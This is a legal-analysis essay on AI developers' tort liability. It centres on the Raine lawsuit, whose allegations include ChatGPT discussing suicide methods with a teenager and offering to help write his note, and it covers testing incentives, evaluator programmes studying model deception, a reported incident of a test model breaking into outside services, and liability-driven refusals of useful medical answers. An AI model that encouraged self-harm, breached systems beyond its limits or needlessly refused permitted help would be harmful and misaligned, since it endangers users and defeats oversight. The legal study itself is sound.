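According to the *First Amended Complaint* by Edelson PC, the family's lawyers, Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and by late autumn was telling it about his anxiety and thoughts of suicide. From January 2025, ChatGPT discussed methods with him. It later discouraged him from leaving a sign of his plans for his family to find, and offered to help him write a note. He died on 11 April 2025, aged sixteen.

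The family claims that OpenAI cut short the safety testing of GPT-4o, the model Adam used. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, allegedly learned that Google would present a new model on 14 May 2024 and moved GPT-4o's launch up to 13 May, reducing months of planned safety evaluation to one week. When safety staff asked for more time for red-teaming, Altman allegedly overruled them personally. The family's lawyers quote an OpenAI employee as saying, "We basically failed at the process." They attribute the one-week figure to unnamed reports, so they would need a witness or a document to prove it at trial.

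Even if all of this is true, OpenAI has a good answer. The complaint relies partly on an admission by the company's preparedness team that its work was "squeezed", but that team evaluates catastrophic risks. A longer evaluation of those risks might still not have covered months of conversation with a suicidal teenager. The family has to show what the missing weeks of testing would have found. GPT-4o had also been in use for almost eleven months when Adam died, so what OpenAI learned from its users in that time may matter more than how long it tested the model before release.

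The amended complaint relies more on OpenAI's rules for ChatGPT's behavior. From July 2022, the company's guidelines called for ChatGPT to refuse requests for content that promoted, encouraged or depicted self-harm. Five days before GPT-4o's launch, OpenAI replaced them with the Model Spec. Under it, the assistant was to let people in distress feel heard, encourage them to seek support and offer crisis resources, but it "should not change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, OpenAI left self-harm off its list of disallowed content and covered it in a section on taking extra care in risky situations.

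In that February version, OpenAI also acknowledged that the assistant might cause harm by following instructions, and gave "providing self-harm instructions" as an example. This statement is OpenAI's closest equivalent to Apple's patent application, because it described the general danger two months before Adam died. Alone, it is open to the objection that a general risk proves little in a particular case. The family's case is stronger because they also allege that OpenAI removed a safeguard against that danger. *News Alert* (2025), their lawyers' summary of the amendment, describes the new theory as a move "from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct".

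OpenAI can dispute the family's reading of its rules. The 2022 guideline, as the complaint quotes it, covered content that promoted, encouraged or depicted self-harm, which is narrower than the family's description of a ban on any discussion of suicide. The later rules also barred the assistant from encouraging self-harm, as TIME noted of the May 2024 version. A chatbot that ends the conversation may also leave a suicidal person with nobody to talk to. The family answers that the instruction never to quit the conversation undermined the instruction to do no harm.

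The family's best reply to the general-risk objection is the data from Adam's own ChatGPT account. According to an analysis by the law firm Tyson & Mendes, the complaint alleges that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, some with more than 90% confidence. The complaint also alleges that by March 2025 he averaged 3.7 hours a day on ChatGPT. If these allegations are true, OpenAI had information about one identifiable user in danger, which is much more specific than a line in a policy document.

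A jury would still have to decide whether a score in an automated system means the company knew of the risk. The family also alleges that the system assigned a 0% risk of self-harm to the last photograph Adam uploaded, hours before his mother found him. That score is good evidence that the system worked badly, but it does little to show that anyone at OpenAI knew what was happening that night.

### OpenAI's answer

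OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November 2025. An answer is a defendant's formal response to the allegations and, like a complaint, is not proof. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company argues that Adam's full chat history shows that ChatGPT did not cause his death. It says that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) adds that the original complaint quoted selectively from the chats and that the company gave the court the transcripts under seal.

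The 100 referrals could help OpenAI on breach and causation, because they suggest that it took precautions and that Adam did not act on them. They do not help it on foreseeability, because a company that trains its chatbot to offer crisis resources expects some users to need them.

The number is also hard to interpret without knowing how many messages called for a referral. The family alleges that Adam was sending more than 300 messages a day by April, and that ChatGPT "often gave no warnings at all", which could be true even if it gave 100 warnings. OpenAI described a similar pattern in an August 2025 blog post, saying that ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when someone first mentions suicide but, after many messages, give an answer that goes against its safeguards. The transcripts should show whether that happened here.

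OpenAI also relies on its terms of use. In a filing quoted by PC Gamer, the company points out that its policies prohibit using ChatGPT for "suicide" or "self-harm". 1001rss' *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide* reported that the company also blames Adam's failure to heed warnings, his attempts to get around the safeguards and other people's failure to respond to his distress. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, replied that OpenAI was accusing Adam of breaking its terms by using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

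The ban on self-harm weakens another of OpenAI's defences. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine's ChatGPT Rule Violations as Potential Cause* reports that the company's answer lists "unforeseeable use" among the possible causes, but a company that prohibits a use by name has evidently foreseen it. Defendants often plead alternative defences to preserve them all, and OpenAI does not have to reconcile these two yet. The terms may be more useful for arguing that Adam shared the fault, although in California a user's own carelessness ordinarily reduces the damages without defeating the claim.

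### Hindsight and later fixes

Two of the Raines' most striking documents date from after Adam's death. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI published the system card for GPT-5, a later model, and included results for GPT-4o. According to the complaint, GPT-4o scored 100% on handling requests for self-harm instructions when tested with single prompts, but only 73.5% in conversations with several turns. The family infers that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o's safety almost entirely with single prompts before releasing it. In the other document, the August blog post published on the day the Raines sued, OpenAI wrote that it had learned over time that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions".

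Negligence depends on what OpenAI knew or should have known by 11 April 2025. By the family's own account, the tests OpenAI had run showed no problem. Jurors who have seen the 73.5% figure will find it hard to put themselves in the position of a developer who had seen only the 100% figure. The 73.5% figure is also not a failure rate for ordinary conversations.

The family can reasonably reply that testing GPT-4o over several turns required no scientific discovery, and they allege that OpenAI built it to keep people talking. If a reasonable developer would have run that test in 2024, the law can treat OpenAI as having known the result. The family can fairly use the later score to show what an earlier test would probably have found, as long as the model had not changed much in between.

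It is harder to show what OpenAI actually knew. The phrase "over time" could mean before or after April. The complaint leaves open whether the company discovered the weakness during its shortened testing or "in the ensuing months". It also alleges that researchers, journalists and mental-health professionals had warned OpenAI that GPT-4o was too agreeable, but the passage gives no dates for the warnings. Dated emails and test logs would be far better evidence against the hindsight objection than anything the company published in August.

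The objection is weaker against some of the family's other claims. TIME wrote that the family's lawyers will have to prove that OpenAI knew of the risks and disregarded them. That is close to the standard for punitive damages, which Tyson & Mendes describe as conscious disregard of the risk. Negligence requires only that OpenAI should have known of the risks. The California Supreme Court said in *Barker* that jurors deciding a strict design-defect claim may even use hindsight to judge whether a design carried excessive preventable danger.

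Courts can also misjudge a warning by assessing it without considering what happened afterward. The law professor Eric Goldman criticizes the *Garcia* ruling on this ground in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*. The judge inferred from concerns inside Google in 2021 that the company could have known Character.AI was defective. At that stage of the case, she could not consider evidence of what Google did about those concerns or what Character Technologies changed after its founders left Google. Goldman argues that if Google believed either company had dealt with the problem, it may not have had actual knowledge of a defect in the app that Sewell Setzer used.

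This point is strong against a claim that requires actual knowledge, as Garcia's aiding and abetting claim did, but weaker against a claim of ordinary negligence. A company that tries to fix a danger has shown that it took the danger seriously, and a plaintiff can then ask whether it checked that the fix worked. Plaintiffs can also avoid much of the difficulty by citing a test of the version the injured person was using.

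### Free speech and product status

If a court accepted the free-speech defence, the First Amendment could bar a state from awarding damages for what a chatbot wrote. The judge in the epilepsy case might then dismiss the claim without considering whether the developer had read the lab's paper.

Character Technologies put this argument first in its January 2025 motion to dismiss, according to George Mason University (2026). The judge declined to decide the question at that stage, so Tech Justice Law Project, which represented Garcia, overstates her ruling when it summarises it as holding that the outputs are not protected because they lack human intention. Goldman thinks she was wrong even to doubt that the output was speech, because he considers words strung together to be speech by definition. He thinks the real question is who is speaking. He also faults her for not discussing *Angelilli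 v. Activision*. The Illinois court in that case wrote that "First Amendment protections do not disappear simply because expression is impactful" when it rejected claims that the game platform Roblox had addicted its users.

Plaintiffs try to avoid the problem by suing over design. The judge in *Garcia* accepted this approach when she allowed product claims about defects in the app but not about the ideas expressed in it. Goldman calls the distinction "completely nonsensical". He argues that design choices are part of a developer's expression, and that nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does.

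His objection is persuasive for some features and less so for others. The Raines complain that GPT-4o was too flattering and expressed too much empathy, faults that are hard to separate from the words it produced. They also complain that OpenAI did not check users' ages or stop conversations that its own system had flagged. A court could require those precautions without objecting to any particular idea.

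Goldman answers that the First Amendment prohibits the government from requiring age checks online, so an app cannot be defective for lacking them. That claim is too broad after *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, in which the US Supreme Court upheld a Texas law in June 2025 requiring pornographic websites to verify users' ages. The ruling does not establish that a state could require the same of a general-purpose chatbot, whose output is mostly lawful for children to read. The free-speech defence is also disputed in other cases, including a Florida State University case in which a widow argues that it cannot protect OpenAI's conduct (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

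The argument that a chatbot is not a product would defeat only some of the claims in a case. Goldman believes that product liability applies only to physical goods, not to online services. If the California courts agreed, the Raines would lose their two strict liability claims and have to rely mainly on negligence. OpenAI's earlier knowledge would then matter more to the rest of the case.

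## The view that using findings against developers discourages testing

The notice view and its critics both start from an existing finding, but someone has to look for the danger first. Suppose an engineer at the epilepsy chatbot's developer had proposed running the 200 scripts in January, two months before the university lab published its paper. The company's lawyers might well have advised against it, because a clean result would have helped the company little, while a 7% failure rate would have become the strongest evidence against it in a future lawsuit.

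On this view, if courts give great weight to a developer's test results, developers will run fewer tests or look less hard for dangers that nobody understands yet.

### Why a developer might prefer not to know

Ramakrishnan makes the argument most fully in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (*Yale Journal on Regulation*, 2026). Most of the article defends negligence as the main basis for suing AI developers, so Ramakrishnan raises the objection as a supporter of these lawsuits.

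According to this view, a company that studies the dangers of its product risks bad publicity even if nobody sues. Lawsuits add to the risk because test records can help a plaintiff prove both that the product causes a particular injury and that the company knew it. Proof of knowledge can also lead to punitive damages. The company can cite the same records as proof of diligence, but Ramakrishnan thinks compiling them still "creates attack surface for plaintiffs' attorneys".

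Makers of cars and chemicals are also tempted to avoid testing, but regulators can order them to test and report. Ramakrishnan sees no comparable system for AI. California and New York now require safety protocols against catastrophic risks, but most of the injuries at issue in court are of other kinds.

Society also depends unusually heavily on AI developers, because a few companies hold so much of the expertise and technology. Some of the worst possible dangers, such as models that evade human control, are poorly understood. Ramakrishnan thinks learning more about them is plausibly the most urgent task in governing advanced AI, and finds it "quite disturbing" that tort law can be expected to hinder that work.

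Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability would only partly solve the problem. Plaintiffs would no longer have to prove what the company knew or should have known, but juries would still award more to the victims of a company that had behaved badly. Evidence that the product caused the injury would also become more damaging to the company, because the plaintiff would have fewer other things to prove. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can log how people use it, but one that lets anyone download the model often cannot. If an attacker uses a downloaded model, the victims may be unable to show which model it was. Letting people download a model can therefore expose the developer to less liability, even though it is the riskier way to release it. Under negligence, a jury could find the developer careless for choosing to release the model that way.

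Ramakrishnan concludes that the law must require developers to investigate and reduce the risks of their work, and must empower independent parties to check that they do so before anyone is hurt. This is a change from a September 2024 *Wall Street Journal* article, in which Ramakrishnan suggested that detailed regulation might be premature and that tort law was the better tool.

A hypothetical example shows when developers are most tempted not to test. Suppose a chatbot has a fault that will cause injuries worth $20 million in damages, and that plaintiffs would win half the time against a developer that never tested for it. Not testing then costs the developer $10 million on average. Testing costs $1 million. If the developer can then fix the fault for $4 million and prevent nine-tenths of the injuries, the remaining claims cost it another $1 million, for a total of $6 million. If it finds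 no good fix and keeps selling the chatbot, the test results let plaintiffs win nine times in ten, and the total is $19 million before any punitive damages. On these figures, testing pays only if the chance of finding a fix is above about 69%. A developer may be that confident about a familiar fault but is much less likely to be about an unfamiliar one, which is the kind that most needs investigating.

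### Users cannot foresee what developers do not investigate

Rane describes a related problem in *The Foreseeability Paradox* (2026). People who use AI systems cannot reliably predict how the systems will fail, partly because fluent language leads people to expect human judgement behind it. One image classifier seemed very good at recognising wolves, but it had learned to recognise the snow behind them in photographs. Someone who had watched it succeed would have had no reason to expect it to miss a wolf indoors. Developers could find many such faults with enough time and money, but they have the least incentive to look. So what counts as foreseeable depends on research that the law gives developers little reason to do.

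Ramakrishnan would deal with the incentive mainly through regulation. Rane also wants regulation, but would have courts initially presume, against the developer, that AI behaviour is less predictable than human behaviour and that nobody should use AI where its decisions could seriously harm people. A developer could rebut these presumptions with published analyses of how its model behaves and independent tests on a representative sample of real uses. It would also have to let trustworthy outsiders check the data and code. This work would give a developer more protection in court, and a developer that did not do it would be "fully exposed".

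OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all publish results from tests of how their main systems could go wrong, although Rane's article says they do not publicly reveal any such testing. The Raines took their 73.5% figure for GPT-4o from an OpenAI system card. Rane could fairly make the narrower complaint that developers choose what goes into their system cards and outsiders usually cannot rerun the tests.

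### Ignorance is a poor defence

The most direct reply to the deterrence argument is that a developer gains little by skipping a test that a reasonable developer would have run, because the law can treat it as knowing what the test would have shown. In the example above, if plaintiffs also won nine times in ten against a developer that had failed to test, not testing would cost the developer $18 million, and testing would save money if the chance of a fix were above about 8%.

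This works well for the epilepsy scripts, which a company with a popular chatbot could reasonably have been expected to try, but less well at the edge of current knowledge, where nobody can say which tests a reasonable developer would run. Ramakrishnan worries most about that area.

Developers also want evidence that they were careful. Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer had answered a claim about dangerous misbehaviour by saying that nobody could have predicted or prevented it. The developers instead said they had taken reasonable precautions. In its answer to the Raines' lawsuit, OpenAI wrote that it had tested GPT-4o thoroughly before release, including on users' mental health, and that "GPT-4o passed that testing", a defence that a company that had run no tests could not make.

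But developers who want a good record have a reason to choose tests that the model is likely to pass, such as the single-prompt tests on which, according to the Raines, GPT-4o scored 100%. Liability may therefore push developers towards standard tests with predictable results, and away from open-ended searches for problems, more than it reduces the amount of testing. People outside the company would find this shift harder to notice than a drop in testing.

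Lawsuits also bring out information. A plaintiff who has to prove carelessness has a reason to investigate how the company made its decisions, and Ramakrishnan cites research on car recalls in which private litigation helped uncover defects. The allegation that GPT-4o's safety testing was shortened reached a court in this way. By demanding documents, plaintiffs' lawyers may recover some of the information the public loses when developers test less.

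Outside researchers publish whether or not their findings can be used against developers. A university lab does not pay damages when a developer's chatbot hurts someone, so keeping the lab's paper out of court would not make the lab more willing to test, and would give the developer one less reason to act on the results. The deterrence argument is about a developer's own investigations, and is a weak reason to discount findings from anyone else.

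Outside testers cannot replace those investigations, though. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) notes that, until recently, these testers often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Some of the most severe risks may arise earlier, while the company is using the model internally. Others depend on the company's own monitoring and procedures, which a test of the finished model does not reveal.

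### What a developer can keep out of court

The engineer's manager might try to solve the problem by asking the company's lawyers to commission the test. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made for legal advice. It does not protect the facts in them, as the US Supreme Court explained in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). The company could withhold the engineer's memo to its lawyers, but the engineer would still have to answer truthfully under oath if the man's lawyers asked what the chatbot had done.

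A separate rule protects material that a company prepares because it expects litigation. Routine testing rarely qualifies, since a developer would do it anyway to improve the product. After a hacker stole Capital One customers' data in 2019, the bank's law firm hired the security company Mandiant to write a report on the breach. In 2020, a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to hand over the report, largely because the bank would have needed a similar one even if nobody had sued. A company that tells the jury its testing was thorough must also normally let the plaintiff see the results.

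Some companies have asked for broader protection, called the self-critical analysis privilege. It goes back to *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), in which a federal judge in Washington refused to let a patient's family see the minutes of hospital staff meetings because he feared that doctors would stop reviewing their mistakes honestly. Most courts have since rejected or narrowed the privilege. In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), the federal appeals court for the western states ordered a shipping company to give an injured seaman the minutes of its safety committee, reasoning that companies have plenty of other reasons to review safety, including the wish to avoid lawsuits. In *Cloud v. Superior Court* (1996), a California appeal court refused to recognise the privilege because only the state legislature can create one.

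The law does more to protect repairs. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 407, a plaintiff cannot use a measure that would have made an earlier injury less likely to prove negligence, a product defect or the need for a warning. The plaintiff can still use it for other purposes, such as showing that a precaution was feasible if the company denies it. The rule is meant to keep companies from leaving a hazard in place for fear that fixing it will be used as evidence of fault. It covers only measures taken after the injury, so if the developer had retrained the chatbot in October, a month before the man fell, the rule would not exclude evidence of the retraining.

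California's state courts have their own rule, and the California Supreme Court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that it does not apply to strict product liability claims. The court thought it unrealistic that a mass manufacturer would risk many more injuries and lawsuits by leaving a dangerous product unimproved, just to keep one piece of evidence from a jury. The families in San Francisco can therefore probably use OpenAI's later safeguards to support their design-defect claims, if ChatGPT counts as a product. *Ault* is also a good general answer to the deterrence argument when a product is already injuring people, but it is less persuasive when the danger has not yet hurt anyone.

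Courts have disagreed about whether Rule 407 protects tests that a company runs after an injury. Most read the rule as protecting the repair but not the investigation that led to it. In *Rocky Mountain Helicopters v. Bell Helicopters Textron* (1986), a federal appeals court allowed the jury to hear about stress tests run on a helicopter part after a crash. The same year, in *Maddox v. City of Los Angeles*, another appeals court kept out a police department's internal investigation of an officer, treating it as part of the remedy. Three years later, in litigation over an air crash in Bali, that court read the rule more narrowly and held that it covers only actual remedial measures.

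Under the majority approach, a federal court could admit a test run after the injury, like the one that produced GPT-4o's 73.5% figure, if it was relevant to the version the injured person used, and still exclude the retraining that followed. The protection is therefore incomplete, because a developer deciding whether to investigate an injury knows that the test results could probably be admitted, even though the fix may be excluded.

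### Evidence from other industries

Nobody appears to have measured whether the risk of lawsuits makes AI developers test less. Ramakrishnan argues mainly from incentives and from experience with toxic substances. Other industries have tried to encourage companies to find and report their own failures, and researchers have studied some of the results.

The closest parallel is probably environmental auditing, in which a company checks whether its own plants comply with pollution law. Oregon passed a law in 1993 that made such audits privileged, and many other states followed with privilege, immunity from penalties or both. The National Conference of State Legislatures surveyed manufacturers in 1998 and found no sign that these laws had increased auditing. Such a survey could easily miss a modest effect, and companies in every state had other reasons to audit.

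In 1995, the federal Environmental Protection Agency reduced penalties for companies that found, reported and corrected their own violations, but it opposed making the audits secret. Short and Toffel found in *Coerced Confessions* (2008) that facilities were more likely to report themselves if they had recently experienced inspections or other enforcement, or if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. This suggests that protection works better when a company also fears that someone else will find the problem. But Pfaff and Sanchirico found in *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004) that self-reported violations were typically more minor than those the agency discovered itself, and more often about paperwork. A developer with similar protection might likewise report only its small failures.

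Hospitals have better data on whether disclosing mistakes increases liability. The University of Michigan's health system began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation when it was at fault. *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia et al., 2010) compared the years before and after the full programme began in 2003. New claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52 per 100,000 patient encounters, and lawsuits from 2.13 to 0.75. Liability costs fell by more than half. The study had no control group, and claims were falling elsewhere in Michigan towards the end of the period, so the programme may explain only part of the decline. Still, these figures are hard to reconcile with the claim that candour about mistakes always leads to more lawsuits.

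Michigan's patients received an explanation and often an offer of money. A developer that publishes a system card offers injured users neither, so it should not expect the same result. Legal protection for candour also seems to do little by itself. Many states have made doctors' apologies inadmissible, but McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi (2019) found in *Sorry Is Never Enough* that these laws did not generally reduce malpractice liability, and that they increased the chance of a lawsuit for doctors who did not perform surgery.

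### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In the autumn of 2026, two of the largest developers, both under public pressure, gave outsiders much closer access to their work. One of them, OpenAI, was already defending dozens of injury suits, and might have been expected to refuse if fear of liability strongly discouraged investigation.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, would have "employee-like access" and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic cannot veto the conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

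METR's first publications show that it could disagree with Anthropic in public, even if readers could not check much of its evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to disclose the redactions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold.

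OpenAI's terms are tighter. Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026) reports that the company's principles for outside assessors, set out in September, include time to fix problems before publication. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that worked inside the company for four months and had the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work.

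Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot that gives Transluce staff six weeks to examine how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access. Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI sees it first and can request redactions of non-public information. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full report. Transluce says this is not comparable to employee-level access, which Sam Altman had promised. Safety researchers told NPR, in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), that the programme fell far short of that promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed but welcomed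 the agreements because "no one was forcing OpenAI to do anything".

These agreements are weak evidence against the strongest form of the deterrence argument. The evaluators mostly study whether models deceive their developers or speed up AI research, and few people could sue over either today. Neither company has announced a similar arrangement for studying how its chatbot treats distressed teenagers over several months, where a bad result would immediately help plaintiffs.

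The arrangements are also voluntary. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a British safety institute in September. There is no sign that fear of lawsuits was the reason. Ramakrishnan points out that evaluators who depend on a developer's cooperation have a strong incentive not to endanger that cooperation, and that many of them used to work for the developers.

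Redaction does not necessarily keep a finding out of court, because a plaintiff can ask for the unredacted report in discovery and a judge can order the company to produce it under confidentiality rules. The company would have difficulty claiming attorney-client privilege for work that an independent organisation did for publication. The full report might be better evidence than a public paper, because the company could hardly deny having received it. If Transluce found a danger that later injured someone, the board committee's copy could show that the company's most senior overseers had been told.

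### Ways to protect testing

The remedies differ in whom they protect. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) asks developers to promise not to sue researchers who test their systems in good faith or suspend those researchers' accounts. This would protect the lab in the epilepsy case from the developer without limiting the injured man's claim. It is probably the easiest proposal to justify, although it does not address a developer's reluctance to test its own systems.

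Researchers may have to accept a delay in return. OpenAI asks people who report software vulnerabilities not to publish the details while it works on a fix. That makes sense for a flaw that attackers could exploit, but when a chatbot encourages people to stop their medication, the delay leaves users unaware of the danger, so a short deadline seems important.

Another option is to let developers report dangers to a government body or a shared database, and to prevent plaintiffs from using the reports. A 2005 federal law already lets American hospitals share analyses of errors with patient safety organisations. The analyses are privileged, but the patient's medical records remain available. States have similar protection for information they compile on dangerous roads to obtain federal safety money.

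The roads law can keep evidence from an injured person. In *Pierce County v. Guillen* (2003), a man whose wife had died at an intersection in Washington state wanted the county's records about the intersection. Before she died, the county had asked for federal money to make it safer. The Supreme Court upheld the protection for records compiled for the federal programme, but not for information that other agencies had gathered for their own purposes. A similar law for AI should at least leave the underlying transcripts and test results open to plaintiffs, and protect only the report and the discussion around it.

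Rane's presumptions would reward testing without hiding it, and the article also suggests safe harbours for unusually open developers in some cases. Deciding which tests deserve the reward is difficult. If a court had accepted single-prompt tests as adequate, GPT-4o's 100% score would have helped to protect OpenAI against the Raines. Rane tries to prevent this by requiring independent tests on a representative sample of real uses, but a court would then need reliable information about how people use the system, most of which the developer holds.

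Ramakrishnan considers making concealment more expensive. Legislatures could impose extra damages on a developer that loses an injury suit if it had failed to investigate or disclose the harm, or to hire credible independent evaluators. They could also make directors pay personally after a catastrophe. These penalties would make ignorance less attractive, but they would apply only if somebody sued and won, which is less likely when nobody has found the evidence. Ramakrishnan doubts that any change to liability alone could overcome the incentive.

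Mandatory testing would take the decision about whether to test away from the developer. It would be most useful for the dangers a company has the least incentive to look for, and regulators could change the required tests as they learned more, but they would still have to choose what to test. A programme built around cyberattacks and biological weapons would probably never have included 200 conversations about epilepsy pills, so the lab would still have had to find that fault itself.

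## The view that liability should not depend on what was foreseeable

Under strict liability, the man with epilepsy could win without proving that the chatbot's developer was careless. He would still have to show that the chatbot caused his injury and, in most versions of the rule, that it was defective.

Supporters think strict liability is fairer to injured people. Suppose another man had the same conversation with the faulty chatbot in February, a month before the lab published its paper, and suffered the same injuries in a fall. In a negligence case he might get nothing, because the developer could argue that nobody had yet demonstrated the danger. Strict liability would compensate both men, and neither would have to spend years finding out what people at the company had read.

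Liability that did not depend on foreseeability would also remove much of the advantage of not looking for faults. In the earlier example of a fault that would cause $20 million in injuries, testing paid only if the chance of finding a fix was above about 69%. If plaintiffs always recover, a developer that does not test pays the full $20 million. Testing costs $7 million if it finds a fix ($1 million for the tests, $4 million for the fix and $2 million for the injuries that still happen) and $21 million if it does not, so it pays if the chance of finding a fix is above about 7%. The real improvement would be smaller, because test results would still help plaintiffs in other ways.

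### Abnormally dangerous activities

American law already imposes strict liability for a few activities. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil gives the examples of rubble from a dynamite blast that hits a bystander and a neighbour's pet tiger that bites off someone's hand. The blaster and the tiger's owner must pay even if they took reasonable precautions. Weil argues for treating the development of the most advanced AI in much the same way. He writes in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that courts could do this themselves by classing the training and deployment of unpredictable, uncontrollable systems as "abnormally dangerous", or state legislatures could instruct them to.

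Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities still depends partly on foreseeability. Under the Third Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law, the activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage. A plaintiff could therefore use published evaluations to persuade the judge that advanced AI is dangerous in general. If the judge agreed, it would matter much less whether anyone had demonstrated the particular failure.

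In *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds* (2024), Henson argues that strict liability suits injuries caused by AI because its developers acknowledge that they do not know what the technology can do, for good or ill. In a negligence case, the same admission might help a developer argue that it could not have anticipated a particular injury.

Strict liability for ultrahazardous activities might best fit incidents like the one OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. A model it had been testing with few safeguards had broken into several outside services, after an earlier breach at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI took nearly a week to realise that it was responsible for the Hugging Face breach. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, argues that no safeguard can fully remove this kind of risk, and that strict liability would spare jurors from deciphering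 cutting-edge research to decide what reasonable care required. It might also make the company that hosts a model and the person who uses it each liable for the whole loss. But Porcaro concedes that the doctrine has traditionally covered activities that threaten physical harm, whereas the known losses in these breaches were mostly the answers to a hacking test.

Chatbots fit the doctrine less well. Courts have generally applied it to people who use dangerous things and refused to apply it to those who sell them. In *Burkett v. Freedom Arms* (1985), a case against a gun maker, the Oregon Supreme Court required the danger to come from the activity itself, not from someone's misuse of the product. OpenAI was using its own model when the breaches happened, but a company that offers a chatbot to the public looks more like a seller.

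Common usage is another obstacle. Weil can reply that only a few companies train advanced models, but the Restatement's commentary treats supplying electricity as common even where one company does it, because the wires reach nearly every home. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of weekly users seems similar. Ramakrishnan adds that dangerous capabilities now rare will probably spread, citing an April 2026 prediction by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark that Chinese models anyone could download would match his company's newest hacking abilities within a year and a half.

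### Punitive damages for disasters that have not happened

Strict liability cannot make a company pay for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth, or that leaves no courts to sue in. Weil proposes that when a smaller accident reveals such a risk, courts charge the developer for it by adding punitive damages to the compensation. American courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, but Weil would drop that requirement.

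Suppose an AI agent has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster, which is an expected cost of $10 million. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the same flaw will first cause a minor accident, a court could impose $100 million in punitive damages after that accident. Before releasing the agent, the developer would then face an expected $10 million in punitive damages (a tenth of $100 million), equal to the expected cost of the disaster, in addition to ordinary compensation.

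Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, also suggests requiring developers to carry liability insurance and putting part of the punitive damages into an AI safety fund. He would announce the rules before the first suitable case, since an unexpected penalty cannot influence what developers do.

The size of the award depends on estimates that nobody can make with much confidence. Developers might also learn to prevent minor accidents without making a disaster less likely. Weil acknowledges this problem, so he would limit punitive damages to cases where the most cost-effective precautions against the smaller harm would also have reduced the larger risk. A court would need technical evidence of this link, and red-team findings would be an obvious source. A test showing that the same flaw let an agent delete a customer's files and evade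 its operators' controls would be much more useful than one showing only that the agent deleted files. Published findings would therefore still affect how much a developer paid, even if liability no longer depended on them.

### Benefits to other people

Ramakrishnan objects that strict liability would make developers pay for all the harm they cause but would not reward them for all the good they do. If a chatbot teaches thousands of people to code and one of them uses the skill to steal somebody's cryptocurrency, strict liability for misuse would make the developer pay for the theft. But the developer would collect, in subscription fees, only a small part of the value that the other students gained.

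Strict liability can also discourage developers from answering medical questions, even when the answers do more good than harm. Suppose a chatbot's answers about missed doses are worth $10 million a year to its users, earn the developer $1 million and, despite reasonable care, lead to $2 million in injuries. Under strict liability, the developer loses $1 million a year by answering, so it tells the chatbot to refuse. Users and the developer together lose $8 million in net benefits. Under negligence, the developer can keep answering as long as it is careful, but the injured people bear the $2 million.

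An old reply is that a business should close if it cannot pay for the damage it does, and an English court took that view of a dangerous machine in *Powell v. Fall* (1880). Ramakrishnan answers that liability has probably driven some very useful products, including vaccines, off the market or reduced their production. Liability would also affect many smaller decisions about what a model should say, even if the developer stayed in business.

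Weil and the economist Steven Shavell would keep strict liability and have governments subsidise activities that benefit other people. Subsidies seem unlikely to stop developers from blocking risky but useful answers, because a developer with a large general grant would still lose money each time it allowed one. Only a subsidy for particular capabilities in particular circumstances would change this, and the government would need to know a great deal about how people use chatbots.

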